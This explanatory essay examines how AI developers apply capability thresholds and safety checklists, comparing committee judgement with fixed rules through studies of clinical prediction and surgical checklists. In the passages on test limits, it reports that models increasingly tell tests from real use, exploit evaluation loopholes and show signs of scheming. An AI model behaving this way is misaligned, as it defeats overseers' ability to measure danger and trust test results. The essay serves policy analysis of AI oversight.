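# How AI developers apply capability thresholds and safety checklists, and how much judgement remains

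## What safety frameworks, thresholds and checklists are

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from those models, such as helping someone make biological weapons or attack computer systems on a large scale. In its framework, a company describes levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and commits to testing its models for them. It also commits to safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches a threshold. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

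In the first week of August 2026, OpenAI had new test results for Astra, an unreleased model, that showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. The company had to say whether Astra had reached the cybersecurity level it calls Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule this out, given the tests and expert assessments. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. On 5 November, the company gave the same rating to a second model, built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

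The two answers about Astra differ in strength. A company rules out a threshold when it concludes from evidence that a model is below it. If the company cannot rule the threshold out, it cannot conclude that the model is below, but it has not shown that the model is above either. The threshold's wording leaves room for cases where neither conclusion is established. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This definition includes no score, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened".

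### From a test result to a release

At OpenAI that decision goes through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI published the procedure below in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on its way.

Before deployment, every model that the framework covers goes through a suite of automated tests. These are proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for an ability that nobody can test directly, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. This is an alert threshold, a result that prompts a closer look. Staff send the committee a Capabilities Report with the results and anything that affects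 how to read them. The committee then makes a determination, the company's formal decision on whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If it needs more evidence first, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

The committee may conclude that a model lacks the capability if its scores stay under the indicative thresholds, but it does not have to. If a score exceeds a threshold, the committee still applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes judging how sound the tests were.

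The steps that follow a determination are more tightly fixed. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk must be in place before deployment. For a Critical model, they must also be in place during development, and OpenAI's stated rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second document, the Safeguards Report. The committee judges whether they suffice and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides on release.

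An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a strict one. The company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the existing thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. Even in this commitment, the condition is harder to check than the action, because the safeguards a company must install can be verified, while the decision about whether it must install them rests on an opinion about how far is far enough.

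### What a threshold can measure

Regulators have often based thresholds on training compute instead, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Anyone with the training records can apply such a rule, and two people who apply it should get the same answer.

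A compute threshold is an imprecise test because computation is only loosely related to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that better algorithms may produce a high-risk system with less computation than people once thought necessary. A compute threshold can miss such a model while flagging many large, harmless ones for evaluation. The Forum would use it at best as a first filter.

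A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data on how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for advanced AI, and some of its failures may have no precedent. Setting a risk threshold for AI would also mean deciding how much expected harm to accept in return for the benefits, a question the Forum would put to a wide group of parties.

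Most developers have adopted capability thresholds as a compromise. An example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A company can test for that ability more easily than it can estimate the probability of an epidemic, and the ability is more closely tied to the harm than a count of operations is, though it is still a stand-in for the harm itself. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the underlying presumption that, without protective measures, a model with a certain ability poses an unacceptable risk. This presumption leaves out how people will use the model after release. Meta tries to account for some of this by asking whether a model would uniquely enable one of a set of threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe.

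The compromise leaves more discretion to the people who apply the rule. A company can count computing operations, but it has to interpret a description of an ability and then interpret its test results against that description.

### The documents that result

Outsiders follow these decisions mostly through what companies publish. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests and the developer's determinations. A Risk Report, which Anthropic introduced in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, describes the company's position at a given date. Anthropic has committed to producing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas than those in earlier reports. Besides reporting test results, the company must describe its safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether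 the benefits justify that risk.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must argue that the system is safe, so an absence of alarming test results is not enough by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step, first from research to employee use and then to use by outside customers.

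A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone must complete or confirm before work may proceed. OpenAI attaches examples of safeguards to its framework but warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist". Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report is closer to one. It includes the threats considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and an overall assessment of risk. A reader can confirm in a few minutes that a report includes every item, but this doesn't show whether the evidence under each heading is good, which takes much longer to judge.

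### Where the practice began

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own on 19 September that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the latest count, from December 2025, of twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

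All twelve frameworks describe protections for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine (all except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, though some jurisdictions now have legal requirements for them. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit those requirements.

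### What a rule can settle

A framework can set in advance when a company must assess a model, what evidence it must gather, and what it must conclude from that evidence. A company can be strict about one of these and loose about another, and the arguments for strictness are stronger for some than for others.

Safety frameworks can specify when an assessment is required. OpenAI's covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, and also AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, even if only its own staff will use them. A change in the terms of access, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), can require a new assessment too. Fixed rules like these help prevent companies from skipping an assessment because the release date is close. They take little effort to apply, but they go out of date as companies build new kinds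 of product. OpenAI therefore adds a general criterion, a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, and leaves ambiguous cases to its committee. Judgement also determines when Anthropic's deadlines start. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, in certain areas, than any it has publicly analysed.

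Rules about evidence can require every model to take the same tests under the same conditions, so that people can compare the results and a team cannot pick its tests after seeing which ones give a convenient answer. OpenAI also sets rules for part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Its testers use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. However, Anthropic now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, because the field is moving too fast.

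That kind of flexibility drew criticism when Anthropic revised its policy in 2024. In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one participant complained that employees would now design tests "on the fly" and that the decision would rest with a chief executive who had every incentive to deploy. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified any test either, and that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. The reply corrects the first participant's account of the old policy, but the worry about incentives remains because the chief executive has the same stake when deciding whether to approve a report.

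Commercial pressure is the main reason for settling the conclusion in advance as well, so that a given result counts as crossing the threshold whatever the company would prefer. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds shared across the industry, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under the proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out to the rest.

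Specific thresholds also make companies easier to hold accountable. According to Pistillo, the British government's science and technology department recommended thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve existing frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty predicting what a company will do, or telling afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent in the assessment, three times the median score.

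The case for discretion is that tests can miss dangerous abilities. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A rule that treated every low score as proof of safety would pass such a model. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, and a committee can allow for that more flexibly than a fixed pass mark can. Rules set in advance can also miss new kinds of risk. When OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo notes that later models showed signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer does not share, which that version did not cover. Microsoft says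 its own thresholds are qualitative because understanding of these risks is still at an early stage.

Companies have used this discretion cautiously. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A loosely worded threshold would also have let them decide that the same uncertainty did not call for extra safeguards, and an outsider would have had trouble showing that they were wrong.

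A company could also make a threshold binding in one direction only. A score above it would automatically count as a crossing, while people would still review a score below it. This would remove discretion where the temptation to misuse it is greatest, but it would cause false alarms whenever a proxy test is easier than the real task. Other fields, including medicine, have studied for much longer how many false alarms are worth accepting and whether experts who may override a rule do better or worse than the rule alone.

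## Choosing between a fixed rule and expert judgement: evidence from other fields

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two ways of combining facts about a person gives better predictions, for example of whether a prisoner will reoffend. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he moved this question to the centre of applied psychology. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion. In the mechanical method, someone enters the facts into a formula or table and reads off the answer. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count group discussion, such as a case conference about a patient, as part of the clinical method. By that definition, OpenAI's Safety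 Advisory Group uses the clinical method when it applies "holistic judgment" to test results.

### Formulas against experts

In nearly all of Meehl's roughly twenty comparisons, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Meehl put the experts' share of wins slightly lower, at no more than 5 per cent, in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

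An average advantage of 10 per cent is modest, and in many of the studies the two methods performed about equally well. But even when a formula does no better than an expert, it is cheaper to use, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Aegisdottir (2006) describes the statistical method as potentially 100 per cent reproducible. A psychologist's impression that a client may be suicidal is not fully reproducible. Reproducibility matters to outsiders who want to check a company's decision.

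The experts' weakness seems to lie in combining several pieces of information into a decision. Kuncel (2013) notes that people are less good at this than at collecting the information, which they do well. Unlike people, a formula gives each type of fact the same weight in every case. The philosophers Bishop and Trout even recommend that experts facing some high-stakes judgements hand their cases over to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". Discovering the formula takes expertise, as they concede, and it usually also takes a set of past cases with known outcomes.

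Even with a good formula, someone has to choose the probability at which to act. If missing a real danger does harm *M*, a false alarm does harm *F*, and the probability of danger is *p*, then not acting has an expected harm of *pM* and acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent, and 99 in every 100 alarms raised at that probability will be false. A large number of false alarms therefore does not prove that a threshold is too low. AI developers cannot estimate *p* from past cases, as doctors often can, so they can use this calculation to think about the trade-off but not to find the right threshold.

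### When an expert should override the formula

Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula, as in his broken-leg case. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include this fact, so the clinician can confidently reject its prediction. The encyclopaedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that the exception is narrow because it depends on evidence like a broken leg, which is objective, can be established with high accuracy, and is closely tied to staying at home. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had such clear information.

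In practice, experts who can override a formula tend to do so too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989 and reported that clinicians who could see a formula's answer and were free to depart from it usually did no better than the formula alone.

For a safety committee, the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg might be a log showing that the testing software crashed halfway through, making the model's score too low. Anyone can check the log, and it bears directly on the score. A general impression that the model is less capable than its results suggest does not meet Meehl's standard. A framework could apply that standard by requiring the committee to name the fact that justifies setting aside a score.

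### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested a different kind of rule, the checklist. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff go through the checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the sponges.

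The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else could have changed between the two periods, though the whole study took less than a year. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues could not exclude this, but the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

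It is also unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff completed all six for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, no patient received all six in either period, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. The share of patients who received antibiotics properly at that hospital rose from 30 to 96 per cent, which may account for much of the fall. The fall at the first hospital is harder to explain by the six steps. Haynes and colleagues suggest that the pause for introductions and briefings helped, but they did not measure how well teams carried it out.

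A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted its list with those in the three months after. The study covered more than 215,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

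The Ontario result is compatible with a modest benefit but not with the halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. This study also lacked a comparison group, and it relied on administrative records, whereas Haynes and colleagues used trained data collectors. About 60 per cent of the procedures were day surgery, in which few patients die with or without a checklist. However, the fall in deaths was not significant among patients who stayed in hospital either.

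The two camps debated the difference in the *BMJ* in 2019, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach and Justin Dimick blamed selection bias. They argued that studies with striking results often single out the hospitals or teams that completed the checklist, which probably differ from the others in many ways that affect patients' survival. In South Carolina, for instance, deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that finished a voluntary safety programme, but did not fall across the state as a whole. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that the checklist needs time, training and support. They cited Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a carefully supported national programme. They accepted that the teams most able to improve are also the most likely to use a checklist well, but said that even motivated teams need tools.

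A lack of training cannot fully explain Ontario's results, because 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or other special measure to introduce the checklist. Nobody recorded how good those programmes were.

### Ticking the box without doing the check

Hospitals may also have reported checks that their staff did not carry out. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported compliance of 99 or 100 per cent. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

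*Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013) reports on elective operations observed at Geneva's university hospitals between March and July 2010. Teams held the pause before the first incision in 99 per cent of cases but confirmed every item on the list in only 13 per cent, so a hospital that recorded only whether the pause took place would have reported almost perfect compliance. For the final check, before the patient left the room, the figure for confirming every item was 3 per cent.

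Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings to score how closely surgical teams followed their checklist. Staff had reported 97.6 per cent compliance, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017), but the recordings showed that they had carried out the list precisely in 73.6 per cent of cases. This gap is smaller than the one in Geneva, so the size of the problem evidently varies with the place and with how strictly researchers score a check. In the interview study *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital staff said that colleagues had marked the list as complete when it was not.

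Staff tick boxes without doing the checks because ticking is quicker and the person who collects the forms sees only the ticks. Public reporting adds to the pressure, since a hospital has to publish its compliance rate but not the quality of its discussions. This may have happened in Ontario, but no one has shown that it did. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so their data cannot show whether the checklist itself does little or staff did not really use it. For a government deciding whether to make a checklist compulsory, though, how staff use it when it is required is part of the policy's effect.

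### Why institutions prefer rules anyway

Accuracy is only one reason to adopt a rule. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to fixed calculations when outsiders distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, Congress required the benefits of the Corps's flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps's figures, and over the following decades it responded with increasingly uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. More trusted professions can refuse such rules. Victorian actuaries told a parliamentary committee that only a skilled actuary's judgement, and no fixed formula, could show whether an insurance company was sound.

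Porter's argument helps explain the demand for precise capability thresholds, since a company can defend a number published in advance more easily than a committee's opinion. This is true even if the number is a poor predictor of harm, so a threshold can greatly improve a company's credibility without making anyone much safer.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, examined the effects of checking compliance in *The Audit Society* (1997), written after audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors usually cannot examine all the work, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it and the records that system produces. The organisation learns to produce good records, but these can drift away from what staff actually do, and the audit then reassures the public only about the paperwork. Ontario's compliance figures are the kind of record Power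 described. An AI developer is similarly tempted to focus on producing good records when it writes a separate compliance document for regulators.

### Conditions in which fixed rules do well

The studies comparing formulas with experts come from fields well suited to formulas. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with Pennsylvania's parole board, which considers prisoners with maximum sentences of two years or more once they have served half. A board like this sees many similar cases and learns within a few years which of the people it released have reoffended. The facts that predict reoffending, such as earlier convictions, also keep roughly the same meaning from year to year. Building and testing a formula requires many similar cases, quick feedback, and a stable link between what people measure and what they want to predict. Researchers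 can hardly compare formulas with experts where the outcomes are unknown, so the 136 studies are poor evidence about fields that lack these conditions.

Frontier AI offers few cases from which to derive a fixed rule. Each developer releases only a few major models a year, and these differ in design, in the tools they can use and in who has access. More importantly, no set of past models includes both some that caused a catastrophe and some that did not, so nobody can compare the two groups to work out which test scores matter.

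Developers get better feedback in some areas than in others. In cybersecurity, a tester can find out the same day whether a model's attack on a test system works. It takes far longer to learn whether a model's advice would help a novice make a biological weapon, and no one can ethically run the full experiment. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, it also does not know whether one would have happened without them.

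The link between a model's test score and the danger it poses is also unstable. The same model can become more dangerous after release when users connect it to better tools, whereas a surgical sponge left in a patient is as harmful this year as last year. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a low score may no longer indicate the same level of danger as it did for earlier models.

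None of this shows that experts would do better. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people also need repeated cases and prompt feedback to develop reliable intuition. A virologist may know a great deal about pathogens but have had no chance to learn from experience which AI models lead to epidemics. Without such cases and feedback, a fixed rule loses much of its advantage in accuracy, but it still has the advantages of treating every model alike and being hard to bend shortly before a release.

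Kuncel's finding suggests that specialists could score each piece of evidence separately, such as how realistic a test was or how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability, and a rule written in advance could combine the scores. Nobody could show from past outcomes that the rule weighted the scores correctly. But the committee would have to state its view of each piece of evidence before it knew the overall result, which would make it harder to choose scores that justified the release it wanted.

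### Lists that prompt and lists that decide

The WHO checklist and Meehl's formulas are both fixed, but they leave different amounts of judgement to the people using them. The checklist prompts the surgeon to review critical or unexpected steps and the anaesthesia staff to raise concerns about the particular patient, but it does not determine whether the team should operate. If a parole board has to follow a formula, the board no longer makes the decision.

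Psychologists assess the risk of violence both with tools that calculate a score and with checklists that leave the final judgement to the assessor. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2010) compared nine risk assessment tools across 68 studies with 25,980 participants. The best predictor was a tool for young people, in which the assessor works through a list of risk factors and then makes a personal judgement. One of the worst was a tool for adults that adds up its items into a score. This shows that a list can leave the final judgement to an expert and still predict well. It doesn't prove that such lists work better than scoring, because the tools covered different groups of people and different kinds of offence.

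Safety frameworks also contain both items that prompt judgement and rules that determine the outcome. Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report prompts staff to consider each threat, as do the example safeguards that developers attach to their frameworks. An alert threshold only prompts judgement if a committee can still decide what a high score means. It determines the outcome if, under the framework, that score automatically counts as crossing the capability threshold.

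Lists that prompt discussion and lists that decide need different checks. Most of the value of a prompting list lies in the discussion, which the completed form does not record, so someone has to observe the discussion from time to time, as the researchers did in Geneva. With a list that decides, staff can fill in every item honestly and still get the wrong answer if the scores no longer reflect the danger, so someone has to keep testing whether they do. A list can also decide only if its items are precise enough to apply without interpretation, and the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is too vague for that.

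## Writing a capability threshold

To write a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm, such as a deliberate epidemic, and must end with something testers can look for in a model. The developer decides who might cause the harm and what stops them today, which model ability would remove that obstacle, how to describe that ability, and which tests will stand in for it. Each decision leaves out something that later decisions rarely restore.

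### From a feared epidemic to a test

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they would face. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), some analysts start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model could contribute. Others start from what models can do and ask how someone could misuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. Developers also consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. The resulting scenario should be specific enough for them to list the attacker's tasks, the model abilities that would help with those tasks, and the other tools the attacker would need.

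OpenAI's framework gives a complete example in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The feared event is an increase in attacks with known agents by people outside governments. The framework implies that many of them are held back by a lack of expertise, so the dangerous ability is providing expert knowledge and help with laboratory work. A model crosses the threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help they could get from other tools. The tests used to assess this ability mainly cover biology.

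OpenAI sets capability thresholds for a risk only if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible path to the harm, the harm is severe, existing tools could not produce it at the same scale or cost, it is immediate or impossible to remedy, and testers can measure the relevant ability. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among the areas that do not yet meet all five, so the framework has no High or Critical level for them. OpenAI mentions stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, as a possible response. The measurement condition keeps the company from writing rules that nobody could apply, but it also means that a danger, however severe, can go without a threshold because the tests for it are poor.

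To choose which ability a threshold should describe, a developer has to guess which obstacle matters most to an attacker. Besides expertise, an attacker needs materials, equipment, money and a way of spreading the agent. If materials are the main obstacle, a model could cross a threshold for expertise without making an attack much more likely. An attack might also become more likely because of a model that stays below that threshold but helps attackers avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a dangerous ability does not guarantee harm, and treats it as the start of a period of heightened risk that may call for closer assessment.

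The wording of a threshold tends to leave out the size of the effect. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to make a weapon, or 100 per cent of them. Of a million people with the right background, 100 could make one under the first reading and all of them could under the second.

The tests cover even less than the threshold's wording does. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could cross the threshold as written without the tests detecting it. Tests that only question the model also leave out the novice, who may not know what to ask, or may fail in the laboratory even with a correct answer.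 Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

### Biological and chemical thresholds side by side

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 for known ones and CB-2 for new ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels make much the same distinction. In the table, Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 framework, which it is rewriting but still applied to Astra in September 2026. Meta's row reflects its 2025 approach.

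| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model must do | Kind of weapon or harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | A weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | "Functionally substitute" for the specialist | A new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
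| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | "Enable" the expert, or do the engineering or synthesis without people | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; without people, any regulated or novel biological threat | Not stated |
| Meta | The attacker in a threat scenario | "Uniquely enable" the scenario | A catastrophic outcome that Meta has specified | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

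For each threat scenario, Meta looks for the "essential" abilities, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version the Forum described in 2025, Google could adjust its security measures if a model's abilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

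Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level look similar but apply to different models. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model adds for someone who is already an expert, while Anthropic's depends on whether a team with money and recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of a specialist it lacks. A model that helped a leading virologist make a dangerous discovery might therefore be Critical at OpenAI but fall short of CB-2, because it could not do the virologist's job. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can make a dangerous agent without human help when connected to laboratory equipment, and CB-2 has no such clause.

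The lower thresholds differ too. Anthropic's CB-1 covers the path from making or obtaining a weapon to deploying it, whereas OpenAI's High level covers only creating the threat. A model that helped a novice produce an agent, but not use it, would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

Several key words refer to an amount without specifying it. Someone has to decide how much help is "significant" or "meaningful" and how much potential for catastrophe is "serious", and two careful readers could set the threshold in very different places. The phrase "uniquely enable", read strictly, also excludes any scenario that an attacker could carry out with another tool, so the second company to build a dangerous model could argue that its model enables nothing unique.

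That problem comes from the baseline, the set of tools a developer compares its model with. OpenAI's High level and CB-2 both fix the baseline at a particular date. The Frontier Model Forum considers a fixed baseline clear and consistent, but says that a developer may find it hard to keep if competitors take fewer precautions. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. Testing against it gets harder each year, because the comparison group has to work without tools that have become ordinary.

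A moving baseline stays current but can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to count but the small additions accumulate. Suppose each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model. The chance ends up about two and a half times what it was at the start, but a rule that applied only when a model doubled the chance compared with its predecessor would never have applied.

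### The revision of CB-2

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. In March 2025 the company had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By the time of the revision, the threshold text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to AI companies' documents.

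Under the new text, a model meets CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. With the model, a well-resourced team could carry the work from designing an agent to dispersing it without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. This test replaces the question of how much a model helps such a team. According to the footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and "a small number" means roughly hundreds.

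Anthropic (2026) states in its log of policy changes that it revised the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision probably addresses a weakness in the older wording. Almost any good research tool helps a team of experts, so a model could approach the threshold just by being useful to scientists, and whether it crossed the threshold depended on how much help counted. The new wording instead specifies the obstacle, which is that very few people can do this work. A model that could take their place would remove that obstacle.

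ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The new wording may better describe the danger Anthropic had in mind all along, but it changes the threshold for some models. A model that cut an expert team's work from five years to two, without being able to replace the team's leading scientist, could plausibly have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

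The new text also depends more on the threat model being right. If the main barrier is practical laboratory skill that the team lacks but many ordinary technicians have, a model could remove that barrier without replacing any world-leading specialist. A full test would mean developing a weapon, so testers can only compare the model with specialists on parts of the work. Someone then has to judge whether success on those parts amounts to the ability the text describes.

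### Limits on ability and limits on risk

None of these thresholds sets how likely an attack may become before the company must act. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should set that limit too. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it names a figure. It might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to call a risk acceptable just because it wants to release the model, and lets it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers.

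Other industries set risk thresholds with precise figures. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

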